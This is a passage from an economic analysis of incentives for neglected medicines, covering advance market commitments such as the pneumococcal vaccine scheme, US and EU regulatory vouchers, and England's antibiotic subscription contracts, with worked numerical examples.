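- Q, the number of doses the company can make each year
- P(Q), the value to the donor of one more dose, which falls as Q rises
- c, the cost of producing a dose
- k, the cost of the capacity to make it, spread over the life of the factory
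- β, the share of the gains from trade that the company wins in bargaining

A donor that owned the factory would expand it until the last dose was worth exactly what it cost:

P(Q) = c + k

A separate company pays all of k but receives only a share β of what the dose adds, P(Q) – c. It stops expanding when that share equals k:

P(Q) = c + k/β

If the company wins a quarter of the gains, it treats capacity as if it cost four times as much. With the $1 and $2 costs above, suppose the donor values the first dose at $10, with the value per dose falling by 5 cents for each further million doses. A donor with its own factory would make 140 million doses a year. The separate company would build capacity only for doses worth at least $9, so it would make 20 million a year.

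The obvious remedy is to add a fixed subsidy to each dose until a fund runs out. In the model this adds no capacity at all. A company with a small factory still collects the whole fund in the end, and the interest that the fund earns makes up for the wait. Kremer and colleagues show that it works better to reserve part of the fund for each company in proportion to the capacity it commits, so that a company that builds half the target capacity can claim only half the money. Better still in theory is a contract that pays only if the company supplies the full quantity the donor would have chosen for itself. In the example, the best version of each design gives these results:

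| Arrangement | Doses a year (million) | Annual equivalent of the fund ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 20 | – |
| Fixed subsidy per dose until the fund is empty | 20 | Any amount |
| Share of the fund tied to capacity | 112 | 515 |
| Payment only for the full quantity | 140 | 360 |

The donor's net cost is smaller than the fund in each case, because it recovers part of the money by bargaining for a lower price. The all-or-nothing contract is cheaper because it leaves the company with no more profit than it would have made without a commitment. But the donor has to know the company's costs to write such a contract. Kremer, Levin and Snyder sat on the expert group that helped design the pneumococcal commitment, and they report that even after extensive interviews the group could not narrow down what a dose cost to make. A donor in that position risks either overpaying an efficient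 producer or ordering too little from an expensive one.

These results apply to a nearly finished product, where the main task is to get a factory built. A commitment to buy a product that nobody has invented yet must also pay for research, so a different design may be suitable.

### How the pneumococcal commitment worked

A pneumococcal vaccine went on sale in rich countries in 2000. By 2009 it cost more than $70 a dose there, according to IP-Watch's *GAVI Gates deploy industry favoured incentive for vaccines to poor countries* (2009). It did not cover all the strains common in poor countries, but vaccines that did were already in late-stage trials.

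Six donors pledged the $1.5 billion in 2007. Italy promised $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. Companies had to believe that the money would still be there years later, so the World Bank took the donors' payments onto its balance sheet and set them aside. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, ran the scheme. Its *How it works* explains that the UN children's agency, UNICEF, invited companies to offer supplies, and that an independent committee checked that each vaccine met the specification.

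A company that won a contract committed to supply a fixed number of doses a year for up to ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. Gavi paid this price from its ordinary budget, with a small contribution from the country receiving the vaccine. The $1.5 billion fund paid another $3.50 for each early dose. The target was 200 million doses a year, and a company's share of the fund equalled its share of that target. The expert group had recommended this capacity-linked design from the model instead of a plain subsidy per dose.

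GSK signed one of the first two contracts in March 2010, for 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the target, so GSK was entitled to $225 million of the fund, enough to top up about 64 million doses. At the original prices, the contract would bring in:

| | Doses (million) | Price per dose | Income ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses with the top-up | 64.3 | $7.00 | 450 |
| Remaining doses | 235.7 | $3.50 | 825 |
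| Whole contract | 300 | $4.25 (average) | 1,275 |

The top-up covered about 21% of the doses, or just over two years of supply, so GSK received the extra money while it still had a factory to pay for. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* records that GSK cut its price to $3.05 starting in 2017, when about half the doses were still to come. That would reduce the total by roughly $70 million.

GSK could not count on all of this income. The standard contract guaranteed purchases of only 20%, 15% and 10% in the first three years, and sales beyond that depended on how many countries adopted the vaccine. Pfizer had signed an identical contract, but in 2013 it agreed to cut its price to $3.30 a dose by 2014, and in return Gavi guaranteed the basic price on 80% of Pfizer's contracted doses until 2015.

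### What the commitment achieved

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviewed the first ten years. It reports that companies had developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children had received one of them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Gavi reported that 49% of children in the countries it supports were covered by 2019, compared with 48% worldwide.

The vaccine produced these results, and some would have happened without the AMC. Two of the three vaccines were already in advanced development when donors chose pneumococcus as the target. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), the first evaluation of outcomes, found that both became available on the schedule their makers had expected before the AMC existed. The AMC fund also provided only part of the money. By March 2015 it had paid out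 $851 million, while Gavi had spent another $1.18 billion of its own on the vaccine.

A second evaluation, by the consultancy Dalberg in 2021, drew on interviews with 71 experts and compared the vaccine's uptake with that of three others available through Gavi, which protect against Hib (another bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis), rotavirus (which causes severe diarrhoea) and human papillomavirus (which causes cervical cancer). According to Gavi's summary, Dalberg found no evidence that the AMC had accelerated research on new products, but did find that it had increased supply, encouraged companies to develop multi-dose vials, which are cheaper to supply, and probably led to higher coverage than the other vaccines achieved. Dalberg added that demand might have been high anyway because pneumococcal disease kills so many children.

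The best available evidence on what the AMC itself added comes from comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with other vaccines. Boston Consulting Group counted 53 countries that introduced the pneumococcal vaccine in its first six years, compared with 19 each for the Hib and rotavirus vaccines. Kremer and colleagues calculated that if pneumococcal coverage had caught up with the rest of the world only as fast as rotavirus coverage did, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. If lives saved are proportional to children immunised, that would be roughly 300,000 of the 700,000 lives.

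If the AMC caused the whole difference, it was a bargain. The full $1.5 billion, plus three doses at $3.50 for each of those 67 million children, comes to $2.2 billion, or about $180 for each year of healthy life, excluding the cost of giving the injections. If the AMC caused only a tenth of the difference, the figure rises to about $1,300. The true figure could be anywhere in this range, because the pneumococcal vaccine had other advantages. Earlier campaigns had made governments aware of the disease, and WHO had strongly recommended vaccination.

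Supply grew quickly but fell short of demand. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) puts the shortages between 2012 and 2014 at up to 29 million doses. They delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it. Boston Consulting Group traced part of the problem to UNICEF's decision to hold back some of the contracts for a future third manufacturer, whose competition would lower prices. GSK and Pfizer therefore built less capacity than they might have. The third manufacturer did not qualify until 2019, so for most of the decade the policy reduced supply without increasing competition.

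### Did donors pay too much?

By 2020 GSK and Pfizer had been awarded $1.24 billion, or 82% of the fund. MSF argues that this was more than they needed, since both already had a vaccine and a large market in rich countries. It says the designers knew too little about production costs to bargain well, and could have set a lower cap if the companies had disclosed them. MSF also objects that the two companies cut their prices by only about 15% in ten years. The price mattered to Gavi's other work because this vaccine took up more than 40% of its vaccine budget, according to MSF's *Gavi should stop awarding special funds*. The sociologist Donald Light had made a similar complaint in *Saving the pneumococcal AMC and GAVI* (2011), which called the AMC a costly "surplus contract" and blamed it for much of the funding gap Gavi was then trying to close.

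Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price at which a company would take part, which can be well above the cost of making a dose. The company has to pay for capacity, and it may fear that a low price in Africa will prompt middle-income countries to demand the same. Countries in the Americas that bought through a regional fund were paying $12 or more a dose. If donors offer too much, they waste some money, but if they offer too little, children go without the vaccine. The economists calculate that cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 would have been a mistake if it had created even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. They acknowledge that the 4% figure depends heavily on what else the savings could have bought.

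This is a good argument for a donor that cannot find out what a company would accept, but it could justify almost any price well below the value of the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment they are defending, concede that at least one of the companies would probably have taken part for less, since both stayed when the price had fallen to about $3. Their reasoning strengthens MSF's case for demanding cost data, because the donors overpaid largely because they did not know what the companies would accept.

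The Serum Institute of India, the third manufacturer, agreed in June 2020 to supply 10 million doses a year for ten years at $2 each, 43% below the original cap, and received $75 million from the fund (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries*, 2020). Including the top-up, that is $2.75 a dose, compared with $4.25 under GSK's first contract. Years earlier, the Institute's executive director had predicted that there would be "maybe a few crumbs left for us" because most of the money would go to large drug companies.

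The Serum Institute's price does not prove that GSK and Pfizer would have accepted $2 in 2010, because its vaccine was somewhat cheaper to make and the Gates Foundation had given it grants for development. Kremer and colleagues think the money held back for later contracts may have encouraged the Institute to enter. If so, holding money back had a benefit, even though it contributed to the shortages. But because the Institute received both grants and a purchase promise, its success is weak evidence of what the promise would have achieved alone.

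### A promise for a malaria vaccine

Kremer and Glennerster wanted to encourage research on vaccines that did not yet exist. In 2005 a working group at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, proposed a $3 billion commitment to buy a malaria vaccine. Donors would guarantee a price of $15 a course for the first 200 million courses, after which the manufacturer would have to sell at about $1 a course.

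For a product this distant, the size of the fund matters more than its exact form. If R is the cost of the research, F the fund, and π the profit the company could expect without a commitment, the company in the Kremer model will do the research when:

π + βF ≥ R

Even the plain subsidy per dose, which does not increase factory capacity, can satisfy this condition if the fund is big enough. But the company can expect to keep only a share β of the fund, so each extra dollar of research cost raises the required fund by 1/β dollars, or four dollars if β is one quarter.

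The model assumes that research will succeed, whereas a real company must allow for failure and delay. In the earlier antibiotic example, a project had a 6.2% chance of reaching the market after ten years, so at an 11% discount rate a dollar promised at launch was worth about two cents at the start. On those figures, a $3 billion reward would be worth $63 million to a company beginning work, more than the $28 million average cost of development and launch after the same adjustments. But a malaria vaccine was a much harder scientific problem. If the chance of success were a tenth as high, the promise would be worth about $6 million, less than half the cost of the first stage of research. Sharing the fund with a competitor would reduce its value further.

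*Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) estimates the same effect for other diseases. To raise a drug project's value by $10 million at the discovery stage, a sponsor would have to increase the payment promised at approval by about $109 million for immune conditions and $469 million for heart disease.

Light had belonged to the working group but refused to endorse its report. He argued in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* (Light, 2005) that purchase commitments suit existing and late-stage vaccines, and that grants are a faster and cheaper way to pay for discovery. He cited a study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that when expected annual revenue from a vaccine rises permanently by $1, companies spend 6 cents more a year on research. At that rate, even a permanent market of $300 million a year would attract only $18 million of extra research annually. Light also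 expected a race for one large reward to make scientists more secretive and to exclude small companies, which cannot wait a decade for payment. He suggested that donors could instead spend $3 billion on 600 million doses of an existing vaccine.

Supporters can answer part of this. Donors pay nothing under an AMC if no vaccine appears, so the $3 billion would not necessarily come out of money for today's vaccines, and Kremer and colleagues present AMCs as a supplement to grants. But a promise is credible only if donors set money aside or accept a binding liability, and either may make them less willing to fund other things. Light's point about small companies is also strong, because many antibiotic developers run out of cash long before approval.

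When a vaccine is still years away, donors must also describe it before anyone knows what it will look like. A company might then meet the written terms with a product that is of little use. The donor could be tempted to approve it anyway, since the money is locked in the fund and the two sides can share it only through a sale. Kremer and colleagues' solution, which they call a "kill switch", is to make the receiving country pay a small part of the price, so that it has a reason to refuse a poor product. But the payment has to be low, or countries may turn down a good vaccine as well. India did not begin using the pneumococcal vaccine until 2017, and Kremer and colleagues think a smaller contribution might have brought some countries in sooner.

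It can be easier for donors to negotiate a price for a vaccine that is still far from finished. The maker of a nearly finished vaccine knows much more about production costs than the donor does and can use this to get a higher price, whereas ten years earlier neither side knows the costs. Donors may also want to change how they treat later manufacturers. Reserving money for them made some sense when two vaccines were almost ready, but it weakens the incentive to be first when nobody has invented the vaccine yet.

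Donors never made the $3 billion malaria commitment. Kremer and colleagues suggest that politicians prefer nearly finished products because companies with such products lobby for them and the results arrive while the politicians are still in office. Malaria vaccines, including R21, have since reached the market without the commitment, which fits Light's view that grants can be enough, though a large reward might have brought them sooner. The pneumococcal AMC could not test whether a promise to buy can start new research, because its target was too close to completion.

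### Covid-19 vaccines and carbon removal

The largest purchase promises so far were for Covid-19 vaccines. In 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine, an arrangement much like the all-or-nothing contract in the model. Regulators authorised the first vaccine for emergency use that December. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, put the government's total vaccine orders at $29.2 billion. They think the orders probably sped up both research and production, but warn against attributing all of the speed to them. Companies could already see enormous demand, and the vaccines built on decades of publicly funded science.

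Frontier, a fund whose founders include the payments company Stripe and the consultancy McKinsey, uses promises from private companies to support technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Many of these technologies are still at an early stage, so Frontier is closer to the original malaria proposal than to the pneumococcal scheme. It may eventually provide better evidence on whether promises to buy can draw investment into early research.

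Nagar and colleagues also see antibiotics as a candidate for AMCs. The hold-up problem does apply to antibiotics. A subsidy on each dose suited a vaccine that donors wanted every child to have, but it would work against antibiotic stewardship.

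## Tradable vouchers as rewards

A sponsor can also reward a new medicine with a tradable voucher, without buying any of the medicine. When a regulator approves a medicine that the market neglects, it gives the developer a voucher for favourable treatment of a different product. The developer can use the voucher or sell it. The reward does not depend on how many doses of the neglected medicine people take, so it does not conflict with antibiotic stewardship. But the regulator must control something that companies will pay a lot for, and a voucher for AI developers would have to meet the same condition.

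The United States has offered vouchers for faster regulatory review since 2007. The European Union adopted its own version in November 2026, which gives an extra year of protection from competitors.

### Faster review in the United States

David Ridley, Henry Grabowski and Jeffrey Moe proposed the American scheme in *Developing Drugs for Developing Countries* (2006), and Congress created it the following year. Kerr, Henry and Miller write in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development* (2018) that the scheme appears to be popular with legislators because it needs no direct federal spending.

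The FDA normally aims to review a new drug within ten months. It gives some drugs priority review, with a target of six months, usually because they treat a serious disease and are significantly better than existing treatments. A priority review voucher (PRV) entitles its holder to priority review for a drug that would not otherwise qualify. A developer earns a voucher when the FDA approves its product for a disease on the programme's list. The holder then submits the voucher with an application for another product. The voucher does not guarantee that the FDA will approve that product or meet the six-month target.

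Congress later extended the programme to rare childhood diseases and to medicines for emergencies such as biological attacks. By July 2018 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers, 15 of them for rare childhood diseases and only six for tropical diseases. The programme is separate from the FDA commissioner's own priority vouchers. Barrie (2026) reported in *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* that the agency put the commissioner's vouchers on hold in November 2026.

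### What four months are worth

A voucher is valuable because the patents on the buyer's drug expire on the same date however long the review takes. Launching four months sooner therefore adds four months of protected sales and may also put the drug ahead of a competitor.

Suppose a drug's sales would climb steadily to $1 billion a year over the first three years. Launching four months earlier brings the whole climb forward and adds the equivalent of four months of peak sales, or $333 million. These extra sales arrive over about three years, so at a discount rate of 11% they are worth $281 million at launch. If manufacturing and marketing take 30%, the company keeps $197 million. It must buy the voucher before it knows whether the FDA will approve the drug. With an 88% chance of approval, the average in the drug cost estimates above, the voucher is worth about $174 million.

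The value rises and falls with the drug's expected sales. Five companies with different drugs might therefore be willing to pay:

| Company | Expected peak sales ($ million a year) | Value of a voucher ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 348 |
| B | 1,500 | 261 |
| C | 1,000 | 174 |
| D | 750 | 130 |
| E | 500 | 87 |

If one voucher is for sale, company A has to outbid company B and pays about $261 million. If two are for sale, A and B only have to outbid C, and the price falls to about $174 million. With four, the price falls to $87 million. Each additional voucher goes to a less valuable drug and lowers the price of all the others.

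Actual prices have varied about as widely. Kerr and colleagues found eight sales with published prices by mid-2018, ranging from $67.5 million to $350 million. The latest of these was for $110 million. In November 2026 Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell for $190 million a voucher it had earned with a drug for a rare childhood disease. Prices depend on the number of vouchers and on demand, which is partly determined by which drugs companies are about to submit for review.

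When Congress extended the programme to rare childhood diseases, it probably reduced the reward for work on tropical diseases, because the new vouchers compete for the same buyers. Drugs for rare childhood diseases probably needed the incentive less. Gosnell, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases*, cite an estimate that these drugs can be expected to earn more than drugs for tropical diseases. Patients often take them indefinitely, whereas treatments for tropical diseases tend to be short.

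Companies that sell a voucher do not have to spend the money on more research. Gosnell and colleagues identified five sales of tropical disease vouchers. Two benefited organisations committed to fighting these diseases, and three benefited small drug companies. Egetis must pass on about half of its net proceeds to the former owners of another business, RTTI.

### Did the voucher lead to more research?

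Kerr and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, used a commercial database that tracks drug projects from preclinical work onward to count 523 programmes for eligible tropical diseases that began after the 2007 law. The average number of new programmes per year rose from 21 in 2000–2006 to 53 in 2007–2016 for diseases with more than ten million annual cases, and from two to 12 for less common diseases. Malaria and tuberculosis accounted for two-thirds of the 523.

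Research on these diseases might have grown without the voucher, so Kerr and colleagues compared it with research on other infectious diseases. This is a difference-in-differences design:

estimated effect = change in tropical disease programmes – change in other infectious disease programmes

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general revival of interest in infections. The estimated effect was positive and statistically significant, but it was clearer for the less common diseases than for malaria and tuberculosis. Programme starts jumped in 2009, when the FDA awarded the first voucher, and in 2016, a year after several vouchers had sold for hundreds of millions of dollars. They also jumped in 2013, but Kerr and colleagues had no good explanation for that.

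Of the 523 new programmes, 445 (85%) had failed or were still in preclinical work. Kerr and colleagues were reluctant to give the voucher full credit, because research on other infectious diseases had followed a similar trend and they were not entirely confident in their statistical model.

The evidence from clinical trials is less favourable. Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the priority review voucher on research and development*, examined trials registered between 2005 and 2019. Their triple-difference design compares periods before and after the law, eligible and other diseases, and trial registries around the world. Comparing registries helps because research on eligible diseases might have grown everywhere for reasons unrelated to a US law. They found a positive effect that was not statistically significant, and no sign of a delayed effect.

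This result does not rule out a small effect, which the study could easily have missed. The comparison between registries may also understate any effect. Foreign developers can earn US vouchers too, so the law may have encouraged trials in other countries, and the comparison would then subtract part of the increase it was meant to measure.

A review published in February 2026 examined all 14 vouchers that the FDA awarded for neglected tropical disease products between 2007 and 2024. US approval came a median of 8.7 years after a product was first approved or used in a country where the disease was common. For the eight products on WHO's list of essential medicines, it came a median of 5.2 years after listing. The review concluded that the programme had mainly rewarded companies for filing US applications for long-established treatments.

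These findings can all be correct because they concern different stages of research. Preclinical work is fairly cheap, so companies might start more of it in the hope of earning a voucher. If most of those projects fail early, few will appear in trial registries. Approvals reflect decisions made much earlier. A drug project that started in response to the 2007 law and took ten years would have reached the market in about 2017, so most of the early vouchers were bound to go to older projects. The 2026 review is good evidence of what the vouchers paid for, but it has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much new research they encouraged.

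Gosnell and colleagues reviewed four studies of the programme and thought a large, consistent effect unlikely but a small one possible. Their conclusion fits the evidence. The number of early projects did increase, but little of the increase can be confidently attributed to the voucher, and few of the projects had reached human trials when Kerr and colleagues counted them.

### Miltefosine and other old drugs

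A reward at approval is worth most to developers who are already close to approval. The antibiotic model used earlier can illustrate this, although the figures for a tropical disease drug would differ. At a price of $190 million and a discount rate of 11%, a voucher has these values at different starting points:

| Starting point | Chance of approval | Years to approval | Value of the voucher now ($ million) | Expected cost of reaching approval ($ million) |
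|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 6.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 26 |
| Start of phase 3 | 60.5% | 3.1 | 83 | 105 |
| Finished drug that needs only US review | 87.5% | 1.1 | 148 | 16 |

The voucher covers less than a sixth of the expected cost at the discovery stage, but it is worth more than nine times the cost of seeking approval for a finished drug. A company looking for the easiest way to earn one would therefore search for a medicine already sold abroad but never reviewed in the US.

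Some vouchers have been awarded for drugs that were already approved before Congress created the voucher in 2007, so the voucher cannot have been the reason for developing them. Miltefosine, sold as Impavido, treats leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies. A regulator first approved it in 2002, and a voucher was awarded for it when it later won US approval. The first voucher, in 2009, went to the malaria treatment Coartem, which had been on the market since 1999.

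The law also did not require the developer to get miltefosine to patients. Gosnell and colleagues estimate that about 56 courses are delivered for every 1,000 cases of the form of leishmaniasis it treats, compared with 136 per 1,000 for Coartem. They had only moderate confidence in these figures because the data were poor. They also note criticism of miltefosine's distribution. Moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness, won US approval and a voucher in 2018, but by their 2023 estimate nobody had shipped it to treat the disease.

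US approval of an old drug helps American patients and adds another regulator's assessment, but it is worth much less than a new treatment, and both earn the same voucher. Aerts and colleagues would award vouchers only to products that are not already licensed outside the United States, which would also limit the supply of vouchers and support their price. Gosnell and colleagues find this less promising, partly because companies have probably used up most of the opportunities to claim vouchers for old drugs.

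Both groups favour access plans, in which a developer sets out how it will make the product available. Gosnell and colleagues also want proof that the developer has carried out its plan. Proof matters because a developer can sell its voucher soon after approval and then has little financial reason to keep its promises. The cost of providing access would reduce the net reward, but a voucher worth $190 million is valuable enough to allow a demanding condition.

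### The European exclusivity voucher

The EU's transferable exclusivity voucher (TEV) gives its holder more time without competition. The European Parliament approved it on 25 November 2026 as part of a reform of medicines law, which enters into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Most of the reform will apply only from 2028, but El Español's *La reforma farmacéutica europea echa a andar este 23 de diciembre* (2026) reports that the incentives to combat antibiotic resistance take effect immediately.

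The new law gives a medicine eight years of data protection, followed by one year of market protection (The Brussels Times, *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions*, 2026). During the first period, competitors cannot rely on the medicine's trial results in their own applications. During the second, copies still cannot be sold. A TEV adds 12 months of data protection, so copies would normally arrive after ten years instead of nine. The extra year helps only if patents would not already have kept competitors out for that long.

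The final compromise text, in the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), sets strict limits:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Number of vouchers | The scheme ends after five vouchers or 15 years, whichever comes first |
| Use | Once, on the antimicrobial itself or on another medicine with EU-wide authorisation |
| Timing for another medicine | Only in the fifth or sixth year of its data protection |
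| Sales limit for another medicine | No more than €490 million a year in the EU in any of its first four years |
| Sale of the voucher | Once, with the price made public |
| Expiry | Five years after the award |

To earn a TEV, an antimicrobial must work against a multidrug-resistant organism and show a significant clinical benefit against resistance. It must also work in a distinctly new way or contain a new active substance for serious infections. These tests should exclude many drugs that differ little from existing ones. The developer must apply for EU approval first, or within 180 days of its first application elsewhere. This deadline would rule out a drug that, like miltefosine, had been on sale abroad for years.

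The developer must also disclose the direct financial support it received for the research and show that it can supply enough of the drug for the EU. Crowell's *The New EU "Pharma Package"* (2026) points out that the Parliament had wanted developers to ensure supply, not just show that they could. The European Commission may revoke a voucher if the developer fails to meet a request for supply, but only if the developer has not yet sold the voucher. A company can therefore escape this penalty by selling quickly, so the EU has only partly solved the access problem in the American scheme.

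The timing rule gives manufacturers of copies several years' notice that a competitor's protection will last longer. The sales limit is meant to prevent the voucher from being used on the most expensive drugs, where a year's delay would cost the most. However, it counts only sales in the first four years, so a medicine that sells €400 million in its fourth year could qualify and be selling twice as much by its tenth.

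### Cost and reward

The regulation acknowledges that health systems pay for the TEV, because they wait another year for cheaper copies of the medicine that receives it. It says the number of vouchers should be small so that most of the reward goes to the antibiotic developer rather than the voucher's buyer. The following example uses assumed figures to show why the number of vouchers matters.

Suppose a company buys a TEV five and a half years after its medicine's approval, and the medicine has €490 million in sales in its tenth year. With competition, health systems would have paid half as much for the same quantity, and the company would have received half of that. The voucher costs health systems €245 million. It brings the company an extra €367.5 million in revenue, because the company also keeps sales that its competitors would have won.

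The extra revenue arrives about four years after the purchase. At an 11% return, and ignoring manufacturing costs, the buyer would pay at most €242 million for the voucher. Governments can borrow more cheaply, so the example discounts their cost at 3%, which gives €218 million at the time of the purchase. What the antibiotic developer receives depends on the next-highest bidder:

| Situation | Developer receives (€ million) | Health systems pay (€ million) | Cost per euro of reward |
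|---|---|---|---|
| Another bidder's medicine also sells €490 million | 242 | 218 | €0.90 |
| The next bidder's medicine sells €300 million | 148 | 218 | €1.47 |
| The next bidder expects €300 million, and the buyer's medicine unexpectedly sells €800 million | 148 | 355 | €2.40 |

When the top two bidders are evenly matched, the developer receives more than health systems pay, partly at the expense of companies that would have sold copies. If the next bidder's medicine has much lower sales, the buyer keeps a large part of the benefit. More vouchers would make this worse, because the price of each would depend on bidders whose medicines sell even less.

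Even the best of these outcomes is a small reward for an antibiotic that has yet to be discovered. The project in the earlier antibiotic example would need a lump sum of about $1 billion at approval to break even, more than four times the highest price in the table.

The reward can be enough to make a project profitable once it reaches phase 3. In the same example, a company about to start phase 3 would expect to lose $28 million on the rest of the project. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, a voucher worth 148 million at approval would add $65 million to the project's value.

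The limit of five vouchers also favours drugs that are already in trials. Although not all of the innovative antibiotics approved over the next decade would meet the EU's tests, those that did could claim several of the vouchers, so a company starting discovery in 2027 could not count on one being left when its drug was ready. Raising the limit would reduce this risk, but it would also lower the price of each voucher, and health systems would have to pay for more of them.

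### Arguments for and against the European voucher

Supporters see the TEV as an addition to other funding. In the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026), the German Network against Antimicrobial Resistance welcomed the voucher as an incentive for innovation. The network expects it to complement the reform's voluntary scheme for EU countries to buy antibiotics jointly by subscription, which would help keep a drug available after approval. But the network cautioned that the effect of both measures would depend on their design, funding and scope.

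A voucher can also help a small company by raising a large sum soon after approval, when a launch is expensive and sales are still low. Achaogen, the maker of plazomicin, ran out of money at this point, and €148 million would have covered most of what it spent in 2018, the year the drug was approved. But a developer would still need income to keep its antibiotic on the market after the money from a single voucher sale ran out.

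Critics object that a TEV makes patients and health systems wait longer for affordable versions of a medicine that may have nothing to do with infections. The size of the reward also depends on that other medicine's sales. Developers of two equally useful antibiotics could earn quite different amounts, depending on which companies were bidding when they sold their vouchers. The EU will be able to study this, since the price of every sale will be public and the Commission must evaluate the scheme after the first two vouchers have been used or after five years, whichever comes first.

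The Czech Republic opposed the TEV from the start of negotiations, according to comments published by the Council of the EU. It preferred paying developers as they reached research milestones, along with faster assessment and longer data protection for the antimicrobials themselves. Milestone payments would reach companies years before approval, when many run out of cash, and governments would know the cost in advance. But the Czech government acknowledged that the EU would have to find money for them in its long-term budgets. The TEV doesn't need money from those budgets, because each country's health system bears the cost later through its spending on another medicine.

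## Subscriptions that pay for antibiotics whether or not they are used

A subscription pays an antibiotic developer a fixed amount at regular intervals, however much of the drug doctors use, whereas a voucher provides a single large sum. In 2022, England signed the first antibiotic contracts that fully delinked payment from use, and contracts under its permanent scheme are due to start in 2027. The English fees can help keep a drug available to patients in England, but they are much too small to persuade a company to develop a new antibiotic unless other countries pay as well.

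### Payment per course, flat fee or guaranteed minimum

Suppose a company charges £5,000 for a course of a new antibiotic and spends £500 making it. Its yearly profit, before research and other fixed costs, depends on how the health service pays:

| Courses used in a year | Payment per course | Flat fee of £10 million | Payment per course, with a guaranteed minimum of £5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
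| 500 | £2.25 million | £9.75 million | £4.75 million |
| 2,000 | £9.0 million | £9.0 million | £9.0 million |
| 5,000 | £22.5 million | £7.5 million | £22.5 million |

With payment per course, the company makes ten times as much profit from 5,000 courses as from 500. It loses £4,500 each time a cautious doctor prescribes an older drug instead, so its interests conflict with stewardship. With a flat fee, the company earns slightly less as use rises, because it must make more of the drug for the same money. This removes its reason to promote the drug but gives it a reason to supply as little as possible, so a subscription contract needs firm terms on supply.

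The flat fee is full delinkage, and the guaranteed minimum is partial delinkage. Under the guarantee, the company's income is the same for any number of courses sold up to 1,000, but each course beyond that adds as much profit as it would under ordinary payment per course. The guarantee therefore protects a company from very low sales but does little to discourage it from promoting a drug that already sells well.

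Once a health service has paid a flat fee, each extra course costs it nothing. Australia took advantage of this in 2016 to treat as many people with hepatitis C as possible, agreeing to pay A$1.2 billion over five years for unlimited treatment, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Everything you need to know about the NHS antibiotic subscription model*. But a health service that wants to hold an antibiotic in reserve has to make sure that hospitals do not use it as if it were free.

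### One payment or many

A market entry reward is a payment to a developer for bringing a new antibiotic to market. A government can pay it all at once on approval or in instalments, as in the ten-year reward that Evans and colleagues modelled. The reward is fully delinked if the developer gives up its income from sales, and partially delinked if it keeps some of that income.

A government can give a company the same incentive for less money by making a single payment at approval instead of annual ones. Ten annual payments of £10 million, starting a year after approval, are worth £59 million at approval to a company whose investors require a return of 11% a year. If the government can borrow at 3%, the same payments cost it the equivalent of £85 million at approval. It could therefore pay £59 million at once, save almost a third, and leave the company just as well off. The company would also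 receive the money when it has to pay for the launch.

But once the government has paid the whole reward, it has little power to keep the drug on the market. Merck withdrew Recarbrio from the United States seven years after its approval, and a government could hardly reclaim a reward from a company as short of money as Achaogen was. With an annual fee, the government can stop paying if supplies fail or a much better drug appears. But the company then risks a later government ending the scheme for other reasons, so investors may value the promised income less.

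### England's two pilot contracts

The National Health Service (NHS) in England began looking for drugs for a subscription pilot in 2020. A tender notice on the government website Contracts Finder (2020) valued a contract for one new antimicrobial at £100 million over ten years, matching the pilot's cap of £10 million a year. Contracts for two drugs, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam, began in July 2022. Both drugs treat severe infections with resistant Gram-negative bacteria. Each contract was for three years, with an option to extend it to ten.

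The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the NHS. Its *Commercial arrangement* explains how the payments for cefiderocol work. Shionogi receives a quarterly payment that does not depend on how much it supplies. Hospitals still buy the drug at a confidential invoice price, and NHS England subtracts what they spend from its own payment. If the fee were £2.5 million a quarter and hospitals bought £600,000 worth of cefiderocol, NHS England would pay the remaining £1.9 million. Because hospitals pay for the cefiderocol they order, they still have a reason to consider the cost of each course.

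To set the fee, NICE had to estimate what each drug was worth to England as a whole. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Normally NICE compares a drug's extra cost per patient with the QALYs that the patient gains. For the pilot, as NICE's *Committee discussion* describes, researchers set the price of cefiderocol to zero and estimated the total benefit over 20 years. In simplified form, the benefit in year t is:

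benefitₜ = Nₜ × (ΔQ + S ÷ £20,000)

Nₜ is the number of patients treated that year, ΔQ is the QALYs each gains compared with existing treatment, and S is the saving in other care, such as a shorter hospital stay. Dividing S by £20,000 converts it into QALYs, assuming the NHS can produce one QALY elsewhere for that sum. Nₜ changed over time to allow for more infections and growing resistance, including resistance to cefiderocol itself.

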